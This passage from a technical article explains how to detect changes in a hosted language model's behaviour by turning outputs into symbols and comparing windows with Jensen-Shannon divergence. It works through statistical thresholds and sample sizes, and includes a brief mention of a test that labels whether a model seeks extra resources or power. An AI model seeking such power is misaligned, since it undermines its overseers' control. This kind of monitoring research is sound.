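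The stock-index example must depend on the same effect. Each window has eight of each symbol, so a window that starts and ends with the same symbol gives U a stationary share between 7/15 and 8/15. A divergence of 0.136 requires at least one window that starts with one symbol, ends with the other and seldom switches. For example, eight U's followed by eight D's would give U a share of 0.04.

In windows like these, the method gives extra weight to the final state. That could help predict power surges, because high electricity use at the end of a window may continue into the next hour, and Kang and Zadorozhny counted surges up to an hour after the window. The extra weight may explain their better results on the electricity data, though they didn't test this. They acknowledge that the method can perform poorly when a sequence has few transitions.

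### Pairs, longer words and Markovian divergence

The transition counts reflect the order of the symbols, but the stationary distribution discards it. The simplest way to keep it is to treat each pair of adjacent symbols as a single symbol and compare the shares of the pairs. UDUDUDUD contains only UD and DU, while UUUUDDDD contains mostly UU and DD, so the table shows a divergence of 0.74 bits between them.

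A Markovian JSD compares the transition probabilities themselves. Ré and Azad (2014), in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*, describe a version that uses the m symbols before each one, where m is the order of the model. It replaces the entropy in the usual JSD formula with the average uncertainty about the next symbol x, given the preceding word w of m symbols:

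H_m(P) = −Σ_w P(w) Σ_x P(x|w) ln P(x|w)

With m = 0, this divergence is ordinary JSD. With m = 1, the uncertainty is zero for UDUDUDUD, because each symbol determines the next. It is 0.464 bits for UUUUDDDD and 0.974 bits for the two windows' pooled transitions. The divergence is 0.974 − ½(0 + 0.464), or 0.74 bits.

The chain rule for mutual information explains why the pairs gave the same figure. The divergence between pairs is the divergence between their first symbols plus the Markovian divergence. Here the first symbols have the same shares in both windows, so their divergence is zero and all 0.74 bits come from order. With real data, an engineer can use this split to tell whether an alarm reflects different symbols or a different arrangement of the same ones.

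Ré and Azad tested the method on DNA, whose alphabet has four letters. They joined 10,000 letters from the bacterium *E. coli* to 10,000 from another species and looked for the join where the divergence between the two sides was greatest. They repeated this 10,000 times for each species paired with *E. coli*. The table gives the average distance, in letters, between the estimated join and the true one.

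| Species joined to *E. coli* | Ordinary JSD | Best Markovian JSD | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella enterica* | 4,072 | 2,949 | 2 |
| *Yersinia pestis* | 3,400 | 1,959 | 3 |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | 589 | 271 | 3 |

A random guess would be off by 5,000 letters on average, so ordinary JSD was only slightly better than guessing for *Salmonella*, the closest relative of *E. coli*. Taking symbol order into account reduced the errors by 28% to 54%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because Ré and Azad chose the best Markov order for each species after seeing the results. Every sequence also contained a join, so the experiment measured how well the method locates a change that is known to exist. It did not measure how often the method raises a false alarm.

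Higher orders need much more data. A Markov model of order m over an alphabet of B symbols has B^m(B − 1) free parameters (Cheong, Stodghill and colleagues, 2009, *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences*). For ten symbols, that is 90 parameters at order 1 and 900 at order 2. Treating words of m + 1 symbols as independent draws from a larger alphabet raises these counts to 99 and 999.

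Cheong and colleagues choose the Markov chain's order with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs how well a model fits the data against how many parameters it has. With three symbols and 1,000 outputs, moving from order 0 to order 1 adds four parameters. BIC favours the move only if knowing the previous symbol reduces uncertainty about the next by more than 0.0138 nats on average. A monitor can run this check on old logs before deciding whether to track symbol order.

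More categories also raise the divergence that occurs by chance. For two windows of 1,000 outputs and three labels, this chance divergence averaged about 0.0005 nats. It would be about 0.002 nats with the nine possible pairs of labels and about 0.0065 nats with the 27 possible triples, which is nearly half the divergence in the example where refusals tripled.

### Patterns of rises and falls

Two other methods turn a series of numbers directly into words. Mateos and colleagues write 0 when a value is followed by an equal or higher one and 1 when it is followed by a lower one. Response lengths of 120, 150, 90, 80 and 200 would become 0110. Every run of d digits forms a word, and the method compares the shares of the 2^d possible words. Mateos and colleagues use d from 8 to 12, which gives 256 to 4,096 possible words, and they require each window to contain many more values than there are possible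 words.

The method finds a change by sliding a window along the series and computing the JSD between the window's left and right halves at each position. In one test, on pairs of artificial signals joined end to end, each signal 50,000 values long, the divergence peaked exactly at the join. Another test used four recordings from an electric motor, each with 70,000 measurements before the motor's shaft went out of alignment and 70,000 after. The peak matched the change in all four. Both tests used a window of 40,000 values. The method was also applied to day-long heartbeat records from 15 people, each with about 100,000 intervals. It separated healthy people from patients with heart failure and from patients with atrial fibrillation, although each group had only five members.

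Zunino and colleagues use ordinal patterns, which keep more information about relative size. They take D consecutive values and record their ranking, so 120, 150, 90 becomes "middle, highest, lowest". There are D! possible rankings, or 6 for D = 3 and 720 for D = 6. They recommend the largest D for which D! is still much smaller than the length of the series. When they compared two series of length N from the same random process, the square root of the JSD fell in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the distance that arises by chance.

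They also compared ordinal patterns with the binary words of Mateos and colleagues. One test used 20,000 simulated series of 10,000 values each. Half were pure noise, and in the other half high values were slightly more likely to follow high values. Ordinal patterns separated the two groups better. They also classified different kinds of noise better, except when D = 6 and the series had only 1,024 values, which is too few for 720 patterns.

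Zunino and colleagues compared genuine and simulated heartbeat series with the same series played backwards. The genuine recordings differed more from their reversals than the simulated ones did. The method misclassified one of the 26 genuine recordings, and it correctly identified two supposedly simulated series as human recordings in reverse.

Both methods need numerical data, because categories such as "refusal" and "full answer" have no order. They also ignore the overall level of the values. If a provider halved the length of every response, all the rises and rankings would stay the same, so neither method would detect the change, though a simple chart of average length would make it obvious.

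### D-Markov machines

Engineers who monitor machinery often use D-Markov machines, which are Markov chains whose states are words of D symbols, giving at most B^D states. Jha (2021), in *Markov Modeling of Time-Series Data Using Symbolic Analysis*, explains that one can describe such a machine by its transition matrix or by the probability of visiting each state. Kang and Zadorozhny's chain is the D = 1 case, so its state probabilities are nearly the symbol shares. By the same counting argument, the state probabilities for D = 2 are nearly the shares of pairs, which reflect order. Running their method on pairs instead of single symbols would therefore fix its main weakness, though counting the pairs would be easier.

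*Hierarchical Symbolic Dynamic Filtering of Streaming Non–stationary Time Series Data* (Akintayo and Sarkar, 2017) extends the approach to systems that move between several kinds of normal behaviour. The program keeps one machine for each kind it has seen and creates another when new data fits none of them. It was tested on simulated oscillators, not on text. Jha warns that no general theory exists for choosing the alphabet and the depth D together, and that the choice still depends heavily on knowledge of the system.

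### Where the order comes from in a hosted model

Unlike a motor's vibrations, which depend on the ones before them, responses in a hosted model's log usually have no effect on the next response, because they go to different users. Transitions between responses therefore mostly reflect the order in which users sent requests, and including them can make a monitor worse.

Suppose 4% of 1,000 responses are refusals in each of two successive weeks. In the first week, refusals occur at random, so about 4% of them come straight after another refusal. In the second week, ten people each try a forbidden request four times in a row, so 30 of the 40 refusals come straight after another. The overall share of refusals correctly shows no change. But the Markovian JSD of order 1 is 0.017 nats, more than the plain JSD in the example where refusals tripled, even though the model behaved the same way in both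 weeks. Ordinal patterns of response lengths have the same problem, since a short answer after a long one may only mean that the second user asked an easier question.

The order of the log does contain some information about the servers. A faulty machine may produce a cluster of bad responses that could show up in the transitions, but a burst of difficult requests could have the same effect. Comparing plain shares over shorter windows would also reveal a cluster and would be easier to interpret. Successive replies within one conversation are an intermediate case, because each depends on the model's earlier replies and on what the user wrote in response.

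Within a single response, the model determines the order of the tokens, because it generates each one based on those before it. Counting transitions between tokens is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs. A monitor could instead label each sentence and count transitions between the labels. Suppose every response consists of two sentences of advice (A) followed by one warning (W), and an update moves the warning to the start. The share of sentences with each label stays the same, at two-thirds advice and one-third warnings.

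Whether pairs reveal this change depends on how the monitor treats the gaps between responses. If it runs the responses together, both AAWAAW… and WAAWAA… consist of AA, AW and WA in equal numbers, so the pair distributions are identical. If it adds a boundary symbol, #, between responses, the pairs are #A, AA, AW and W# before the update and #W, WA, AA and A# after it. Only AA appears both before and after, so the JSD is three-quarters of its maximum, or 0.52 nats.

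Kang and Zadorozhny's method fails differently here. If the monitor counts transitions only within responses and uses no boundary symbol, the differences between first and last symbols add up instead of cancelling out. With d = 0.99, advice has a stationary share of 0.5 before the update and 0.995 after it, although its true share is two-thirds both times. The boundary symbol removes this distortion but also makes the stationary distribution the same before and after the update.

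Pair counts and a low-order Markovian JSD are therefore reasonable choices within responses, if the monitor marks the boundaries between responses. The sentences of one response aren't independent, so any test that shuffles the data must move whole responses between windows, not individual sentences or pairs. Users' questions also affect the structure of the answers, so this approach doesn't completely remove the influence of traffic.

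It is less clear how much order would add in practice. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well a classifier could tell which of several chat models had written a response. The classifier was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words. When they shuffled the letters instead, its accuracy fell to 39.1%. These models therefore differed mostly in their choice of words, which simple counts can capture. However, an update to a single model may be subtler than the difference between two companies' models, and it could alter the arrangement of an answer more than its vocabulary.

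## Turning free text into symbols

Comparing windows by symbol shares or symbol order requires a rule that turns each output into a symbol. For electricity readings, the rule only has to divide a range of numbers into intervals. Text has no such scale, and giving every distinct response its own symbol, the simplest rule, doesn't work. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent prompts to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0.7. On average, the number of distinct responses was 98.7% of the number of runs. If two windows share no responses, JSD takes its maximum value of 0.693 nats, whether or not the model has changed.

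A useful rule for turning text into symbols must give many different texts the same symbol. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. When they asked for 20-word answers, each set of 50 responses contained 23 to 50 different texts but named only one to seven albums. They used the album as the symbol.

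### What merging symbols can hide

Merging symbols can lower the JSD between two windows but never raise it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. For any rule f that stays the same in both windows,

JSD(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ JSD(P, Q)

This follows from the fact that JSD is the mutual information between an output X and its window W. The symbol f(X) depends only on the output, so it can't contain any information about the window that the output lacks. The chain rule gives the exact loss:

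I(X; W) = I(f(X); W) + I(X; W | f(X))

The first term on the right is the JSD between the two symbol distributions. The second term, which can't be negative, is the information left among outputs that share a symbol. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) derives the same split for the KL divergence. It also holds for JSD because JSD is the average of two KL divergences.

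The size of the loss depends on which symbols the rule merges. In the example where refusals tripled, the share of full answers fell from 0.80 to 0.70, hedged answers stayed at 0.15, and refusals rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

| Alphabet | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|
| Three separate symbols | 0.0147 |
| Full and hedged answers merged | 0.0145 |
| Hedged answers and refusals merged | 0.0067 |
| Full answers and refusals merged | 0 |

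Merging two symbols loses none of the divergence if their shares change by the same factor. The share of full answers fell by an eighth and the share of hedged answers stayed the same, so merging these two loses very little. Merging full answers with refusals hides the whole change, because ten percentage points moved from full answers to refusals.

A smaller alphabet of symbols can lower the JSD without making the test worse, because it also lowers the divergence that arises by chance. The rule that turns text into symbols should discard differences that don't matter and keep those that do, since no later step can recover what it discards.

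### Words and tokens

The most direct method is to split every output into words or tokens and count them. It needs no second model or list of categories. The alphabet is the whole vocabulary, which can run to 100,000 tokens. The counts change if a model starts using a new phrase often or switches to another language. They don't record word order, so they would stay the same if a model changed from writing "take it before meals, not after" to "take it after meals, not before".

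Word counts also produce a large JSD when nothing has changed, as Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann show in *Similarity of Symbol Frequency Distributions with Heavy Tails* (2016). Word frequencies have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. According to Zipf's law, the share of the r-th most common word is proportional to r^(−γ), where γ is a constant greater than 1. Even a very long sample contains many words that occur only once or twice, and a second sample from the same source contains different ones. These mismatches add to the JSD.

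For two samples of N words each from one source, the average JSD is roughly proportional to V/N, where V is the number of distinct words in a sample. With a small alphabet, V soon stops growing, so ten times as much data reduces the average tenfold. Under Zipf's law, V keeps growing in proportion to N^(1/γ), which gives

average JSD with no change ∝ N^(−1 + 1/γ)

Gerlach and colleagues use γ = 1.77 for their English data, which makes the exponent about −0.435. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the average divergence by a factor of only 2.7. Reducing it tenfold takes about 200 times as much data. The random scatter around the average shrinks faster than the average itself, so large samples from one source differ by a fairly steady amount.

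In simulations with word frequencies from Google's n-gram database, two samples of about 100,000 words had an average JSD of about 10% of the maximum, compared with about 0.1% for samples of that size from a distribution without a heavy tail. More elaborate entropy estimators reduced the JSD due to chance, but generally didn't make it shrink any faster as the samples grew. Even with about a billion words per year, chance accounted for around a tenth of the JSD between the vocabularies of different years.

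Just 500 responses of 200 words each would give a company 100,000 words. If its monitor used a threshold meant for small alphabets, it could raise an alarm every week. The excess divergence also depends on traffic, so a quiet week would seem to differ more from the baseline than a busy one.

Gerlach and colleagues suggest replacing the Shannon entropy in the JSD formula with 1 − Σ_i p_i². The divergence then becomes

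D_2(P, Q) = ¼ Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²

The chance value of D_2 shrinks in proportion to 1/N even when the distribution has a heavy tail, but rare words hardly affect it. Suppose an update replaces one word that has a 1% share with a new word, or replaces ten words that have 0.1% shares with ten new ones. JSD is 0.0069 nats in both cases, but D_2 is ten times smaller in the second. Another option is to keep a few hundred common words and merge the rest into one "other" symbol.

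*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses the JSD between token frequencies to measure "lexical drift". In the experiments, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B tried to improve its own answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness over up to 20 rounds. The lexical measure compares the latest response with the first. It has a weight of 12% in an overall drift index, which also includes measures of meaning (38%), the distribution of recent responses (29%) and format (21%).

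Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of drift using only 54 observations, so the low weight is weak evidence that vocabulary matters little. JSD between two single responses is also very noisy. In Nicholson's test, two GPT-4o mini responses to the same prompt at temperature 0.7 shared on average only 52% of their combined vocabulary.

### Length and other measured features

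A monitor can also compute a number for each output, such as its length, and divide the scale into bins. Five to ten bins are usually enough. The monitor sets the boundaries using old outputs, for instance so that each of five bins contains a fifth of them. If an update made answers shorter and the bins, from shortest to longest, now held 28%, 24%, 20%, 16% and 12% of outputs, the JSD between old and new outputs would be 0.0104 nats.

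*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures that AI monitoring tends to miss, lists the distribution of output lengths as an indicator of silent updates by a provider. Sorting outputs into length bins would have shown GPT-4's answers suddenly getting shorter in Chen and colleagues' prime-number test.

Length bins miss any change in content that doesn't affect length. They also miss length changes within a bin. If the top bin starts at 400 words, a model whose 500-word answers grow to 5,000 words produces the same symbols as before.

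Features other than length can also be used. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a coding assistant's persona during long sessions, computes six features directly from the text: hedging, expressive language, explicit commitment, em-dashes, line breaks and length. Its main scores come from a judge model, so these features provide a separate check on whether the measured drift is just an artefact of the judge.

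If a monitor divided each of the six features into "low" and "high", it could combine them into 2^6 = 64 symbols or keep six alphabets of two symbols each. Separate alphabets need less data but miss changes in which features occur together. For example, if half of the answers are long and half contain hedges, the model could switch from hedging in long answers to hedging in short ones without altering either share.

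### Labels from a classifier or judge model

A judge model is a second AI model that assigns each output one label from a written list. Kaplan uses very small alphabets of labels. When a question offers the tested model extra resources or power, the labels are "seeks", "declines" and "hedges". For harmful requests, they are "refuses" and "complies". Labels preserve the distinctions in their definitions but not differences in wording, so rephrasing a refusal does not change its label.

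Small details of the labelling rule can change the result. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini to classify a borrower whose correct rating was medium risk. With one version of the prompt, some responses began with "High risk" but gave the correct rating further down. A rule that takes the first rating counts these as errors. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino considered the whole response, every answer was correct.

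Kaplan later merges his labels into "aligned" and "not aligned", and counts hedging as "not aligned". A model that switched from hedging to openly seeking more power would therefore get the same score. Similarly, an early version of his test covered seven kinds of behaviour, and its overall score didn't change even though two of them had clearly shifted.

Labels for refusals and hedges don't measure accuracy. Suppose a company's model gives 900 full answers, 60 partial answers and 40 refusals in each of two weeks, but the number of full answers that are wrong rises from 45 to 270. The JSD between the two weeks' label distributions is zero. If the company splits full answers into correct and wrong ones, the JSD is 0.053 nats, more than three times the value in the example where refusals tripled.

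Labeling responses as correct or incorrect requires a person or program that knows the right answers. Labeling what each response says doesn't, and it can sometimes reveal a change that broader labels miss. To reach its score in the prime-number test, the March version of GPT-4 must have answered "prime" for at least a third of the numbers, while the June version almost never did. The labels "prime" and "composite" would have revealed this change, which the labels "answered" and "refused" could have missed.

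### Clusters of text embeddings

Clustering turns texts into symbols without needing a list of categories in advance. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which measures how closely machine-written text resembles human writing, popularised the approach. It first uses the language model GPT-2 Large to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, and each text's group number becomes its symbol. To form the groups, k-means assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the groups settle.

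Pillutla and colleagues used 500 clusters by default and 5,000 machine-written texts for each combination of model and settings. Their final score, MAUVE, is the area under a curve of KL divergences rather than JSD. When Pimentel and colleagues tested several divergences on eight versions of GPT-2, they found that the clusters, not the curve, explained why MAUVE agreed so well with human ratings. JSD on the same clusters did slightly better than MAUVE.

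Varying k from 100 to 5,000 hardly changed how MAUVE ranked the models. However, the scores could change, so an alarm threshold set for one k may be wrong for another.

Clusters preserve broad similarities between texts, but it is hard to know exactly which ones. Pimentel and colleagues tested this by altering 2,500 human-written texts and comparing them with 2,500 unaltered ones. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, producing a smaller divergence from the unaltered texts than GPT-2's output did. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words or removing common words such as "that" and "so" had a very large one.

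A monitor with clusters like these could detect truncated or scrambled output but miss a loss of basic grammar. It would probably also miss many factual errors, since an answer that names the wrong city can be almost identical to the correct one.

The texts used to build the clusters matter too. Clusters built from general web pages revealed little about the topic or author of texts from other collections, but clusters built from those collections revealed much more. A company should therefore build its clusters from its own model's outputs.

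Another weakness is that k-means assigns every text to a cluster, even a text unlike any it has processed before. A monitor can add an "other" symbol for any text further from its nearest centre than, say, 99% of old outputs were. Judge models also need an "other" label, because even a long trial can miss some possible answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased the runs for one prompt from 50 to 300, the number of different albums in the answers rose from 7 to 11.

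### Why the rule must stay frozen

The data-processing inequality applies only if both windows go through the same rule. If the rule changes between them, JSD can rise above zero even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose that in both weeks 85% of outputs are clear answers, 5% are clear refusals and 10% are borderline. In week 1, the judge labels the borderline outputs as answers. Its provider then updates the judge, which labels them as refusals in week 2. The measured refusal rate rises from 5% to 15% and the JSD is 0.0145 nats, the same as if refusals had tripled.

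A retrained clusterer can cause even larger errors, because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. If two clusters contain 80% and 20% of the outputs and merely swap numbers, the JSD is 0.193 nats. Matching the clusters by their centres fixes the numbering, but the boundaries between them will still have moved. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering both samples together anew for each comparison. That is fair for a single comparison, but weekly values would each use a different alphabet, so they would not form a reliable trend.

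Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same and the judge can detect at least part of the change. He found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the model rather than the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would. A stable judge is therefore more useful for monitoring than a slightly more accurate one that changes.

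A judge that is itself a hosted model is a problem, because its provider can change it silently too. The safest choice is an open-weight judge that the company runs itself, with fixed weights, software, instructions and settings. Other rules for turning text into symbols also have parts to save: the tokeniser that splits text into tokens, the bin boundaries, or the embedding model and cluster centres. A company that has to replace its judge can use the new one to relabel the stored baseline outputs, but only if it kept the text and not just the symbols.

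If the monitor sends its own prompts, their format must also stay fixed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino told Gemini that the user was Nigerian, then asked for the best album in a second message. The answers varied across 300 runs. When they put both in a single message, they got the same album every time. A routine software edit that changes the format of the monitor's prompts could therefore look like an update to the model.

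### Checking the rule on stored outputs

To check whether the rule has changed, the monitor can keep an archive of, say, 1,000 old outputs and relabel it before every comparison. The texts stay the same, so any difference in the labels comes from the rule. Bins and saved clusters should give the same symbols every time. A judge model may vary slightly from run to run, so the company should label the archive twice on the first day to learn how much disagreement is normal.

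This check has to compare the labels one output at a time. If an updated judge relabeled 30 answers as refusals and 30 refusals as answers, each label's share would stay the same, so the JSD between the old and new label distributions would be zero even though 6% of the labels had changed.

People should also label a sample of the archive, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Consistent errors hide changes, though they don't cause false alarms. Suppose a judge misses 20% of refusals and wrongly labels 5% of other outputs as refusals. If the true refusal rate rises from 5% to 15%, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to 16.25%. The JSD is then 0.0065 nats, less than half of the 0.0145 that a perfect judge would give.

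A table of which labels the judge confuses shows how to improve the alphabet. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, did this at Microsoft for labels that describe users' requests. They started with 450 sets of labels, had an AI model write three requests to fit each set, and had a classifier label the requests. Where the classifier's labels differed from the original ones, they merged categories that it confused, split broad ones and rewrote definitions. The average mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.282 to 0.158.

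After these revisions, the classifier still often labelled rarer emotions such as curiosity as "neutral", so a rise in curious requests would be partly hidden. The method also tests only whether the labels are consistent. If the model that writes the requests and the classifier apply a label wrongly in the same way, the test will not detect the error.

The remaining check is to plant a known change in the archive. A tester can copy some old outputs, then shorten them, replace correct answers with wrong ones, or mix in responses from another model, and apply the rule to the edited set. If the symbol shares barely change, the alphabet is unsuitable for detecting that kind of edit. Pimentel and colleagues' edited texts are a good model for this test, which costs little because it needs no new outputs from the endpoint.

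### The lack of tests on hosted models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested JSD between symbolised outputs on real updates to a hosted model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino come closest, proposing to store the distribution of answers to each prompt and later use JSD or total variation to compare new answers with it. This requires only ordinary access to the endpoint. But their experiments changed the prompts, not the model, so the results don't show how often the method would detect an update or raise a false alarm.

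A Microsoft product with hundreds of millions of users uses Levit and colleagues' system, which labels each request on 21 dimensions, such as intent and tone, with alphabets of 4 to 25 values. The system uses the square root of JSD to compare how often each value occurs in the company's test questions and in users' requests. This measures whether the test questions resemble what users ask, not whether the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues have tried change detectors on live endpoints, but these compare first tokens or, in their earlier work, log-probabilities.

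The method can at least be applied to older results. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. With the labels "answered" and "not answered", this drop gives a JSD of 0.030 nats, twice the value in the example where refusals tripled. But this is a large change between two known versions, so it provides little evidence about how well the method would detect subtle or partial changes, which are the hardest to detect.

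### Choosing an alphabet for a stated concern

The best starting point is a specific worry, such as "the model might stop warning people about drug interactions". The company can then write down two typical outputs, one from before that change and one from after. A suitable rule gives these two outputs different symbols and ignores most other differences. The table gives some examples.

| Concern | Possible symbols | A change they would miss |
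|---|---|---|
| More refusals | Full answer, partial answer, refusal | Wrong answers in the usual tone |
| Wrong answers | Correct, wrong, no answer (on questions with known answers) | Errors on other subjects |
| Output that breaks other software | Valid format, invalid format | Valid format with wrong values |
| Missing warnings | Warning at the start, warning later, no warning | Warnings that are no longer accurate |
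| Answers that are too short or too long | Five length bins | Different content of the same length |
| Nothing specific | 20 to 50 clusters of old outputs, and "other" | Small factual errors |

The number of symbols should suit the amount of data. With MAUVE's 500 clusters, a window of 1,000 outputs would average only two per cluster, so most of the differences between windows would be due to chance.

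A company with several concerns can use a separate small alphabet for each. Combining three refusal labels, five length bins and three warning labels into one alphabet would give 45 symbols, many of which would rarely occur. Separate alphabets keep the count for each symbol higher and make an alarm easier to interpret, but each additional alphabet adds another chance of a false alarm.

Rare but serious outputs need their own symbol, because merging them with common outputs would hide them. Even then, JSD may not help much. If dangerous instructions rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of outputs, a window of 1,000 outputs would contain about five instead of one, and the JSD would be only 0.0007 nats. Having someone read every such case is better than waiting for a statistical alarm.

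## Setting a threshold for an alarm

The JSD between two windows of outputs from an unchanged model is almost never exactly zero, because the windows rarely contain the same number of each symbol. Suppose a model always refuses 5% of requests, hedges on 15% and fully answers the rest. A window of 200 outputs contains 10 refusals on average, but 7 or 13 would be common. Only about one in 200 pairs of such windows matches on all three counts. Every mismatch raises the JSD, so a surplus of one symbol can't cancel out a shortage of another. The alarm threshold must therefore be higher than most of the values that arise by chance.

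### How much divergence arises by chance

When two windows have similar shares, JSD is close to a sum of squares. Let d_i = p_i − q_i be the difference in a symbol's share and m_i its average share, so that p_i = m_i + d_i/2. The approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 then gives

D(P‖M) ≈ Σ_i (m_i + d_i/2)(d_i/(2m_i) − d_i²/(8m_i²)) ≈ Σ_i d_i²/(8m_i)

The linear terms in d_i cancel because the differences add up to zero, and the terms in d_i³ are too small to matter. D(Q‖M) has the same value, and so does JSD, which is the average of D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M).

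Now suppose that nothing has changed and that all outputs are independent. In windows of n_1 and n_2 outputs, d_i has a mean of zero and a variance of s_i(1 − s_i)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2), where s_i is the symbol's true share. The average of d_i²/s_i is therefore (1 − s_i)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2). Adding up 1 − s_i over all B symbols gives B − 1. In large windows the differences follow a bell curve, and the result is

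JSD ≈ (1/8)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2) × χ²_{B−1}

The last factor is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. It is the sum of B − 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve, and its average is B − 1.

In 2002, Grosse and colleagues published approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of JSD in random, uncorrelated sequences. Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive the chi-square formula in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) and present it as new, but Kang and Zadorozhny's 2018 threshold is the same formula for two windows of equal size.

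Grosse and colleagues also explained why the chi-square distribution applies, and Ré and Azad restate their explanation. If each window's weight is proportional to its size, the JSD times the total number of outputs, N, is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better two separate sets of shares fit the data than a single set does. By a standard theorem, twice this ratio follows a chi-square distribution when the true shares are the same in both windows.

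The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a divergence at least as large as the observed one. With three symbols and two equal windows, the formula reduces to

p = exp(−N × JSD)

In the example where refusals tripled, JSD was 0.0147 nats. With 200 outputs in each window, p is exp(−400 × 0.0147), or about 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change. With 50 in each, the same shares give a p of about 0.23, which is very weak evidence.

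For equal windows of n outputs with B possible symbols, the chance divergence averages (B − 1)/(4n). With 1,000 outputs per window, that is 0.0005 nats for three symbols but 0.025 nats for 100 symbols, which is more than the real shift of 0.0147 nats in the example. A test could still detect that shift with 100 symbols, because the shift would raise the average JSD to about 0.040 nats, and only 5% of chance values exceed 0.031 nats. But anyone reading the raw JSD on a dashboard would be misled. Subtracting the chance average from each JSD makes it easier to compare weeks with few outputs to weeks with many.

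### Why a fixed cut-off has no fixed false-alarm rate

Suppose a company decides to raise an alarm whenever JSD exceeds 0.01 nats. The formula gives the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed:

| Outputs per window | 3 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 14% | 91% |
| 200 | 2% | 53% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The same cut-off can therefore trigger an alarm almost every time or almost never. With 100 symbols and 1,000 outputs, it would again trigger one almost every time.

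The usual cut-offs for the Population Stability Index (PSI), 0.10 and 0.25, have the same problem. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, note that banks use them without reference to error rates. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the cut-offs to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. They also simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and compared each one with a fixed set of equal shares. The next table shows how often PSI reached 0.25, the level at which a bank would rebuild its model.

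| Sample size | No shift, 5 categories | No shift, 10 categories | True PSI of 0.1, 5 categories | True PSI of 0.1, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The low rates in the bottom right are expected, because a true PSI of 0.1 is well below the cut-off of 0.25 and a large sample measures it accurately. Potgieter and colleagues consider these rates failures to detect a real shift, which is a little harsh. The 23.6% is harder to defend, because it means that a bank with 50 borrowers in ten categories would rebuild its model after almost a quarter of its checks, even if its borrowers never changed.

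### Simulated false alarms and power

The chi-square thresholds were meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested them on simulated data sorted into ten bins. They measured false alarms by comparing samples from the same bell curve, and power by moving one curve's mean by a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Sample size (both samples) | False alarms, JSD | False alarms, PSI | Power, JSD | Power, PSI |
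|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 27% | 32% |
| 400 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 55% | 57% |
| 600 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 85% | 85% |
| 800 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 84% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 4.1% | 97% | 96% |

Karasan and Hekimoğlu conclude that JSD causes fewer false alarms than PSI but needs larger samples. The difference in power is small, and at least part of it is due to PSI's threshold being effectively looser. If the thresholds were set to give equal false-alarm rates, the two measures would probably perform about equally well.

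The simulated false-alarm rates should approach 5% as the samples grow, but they stay below it, perhaps because the outermost bins were nearly empty. Power should rise with sample size, yet it dips slightly between 600 and 800. In a separate check with samples of 500, the average JSD was 0.0023, about half of the 0.0045 that the formula gives for two samples of that size. A value of 0.0023 would be right for two samples of 1,000, or for one sample of 500 compared with fixed shares. The simulations therefore support the general shape of the formula better than its exact false-alarm rate.

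### How many outputs a monitor needs

The test's power to detect a real change depends mainly on 4n × JSD, where n is the number of outputs in each of two equal windows. With three symbols and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this product must be about 9.6 for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. The table applies this to a refusal rate that rises from 5% as refusals replace full answers.

| New refusal rate | JSD (nats) | Outputs needed per window |
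|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0147 | 160 |
| 10% | 0.0047 | 520 |
| 7% | 0.0009 | 2,700 |
| 6% | 0.00024 | 9,900 |

Halving a small change in shares cuts the JSD to about a quarter, so detecting the smaller change takes about four times as many outputs. A larger alphabet also increases the number of outputs required. Detecting a JSD of 0.0147 nats takes about 265 outputs per window with ten symbols and 680 with 100.

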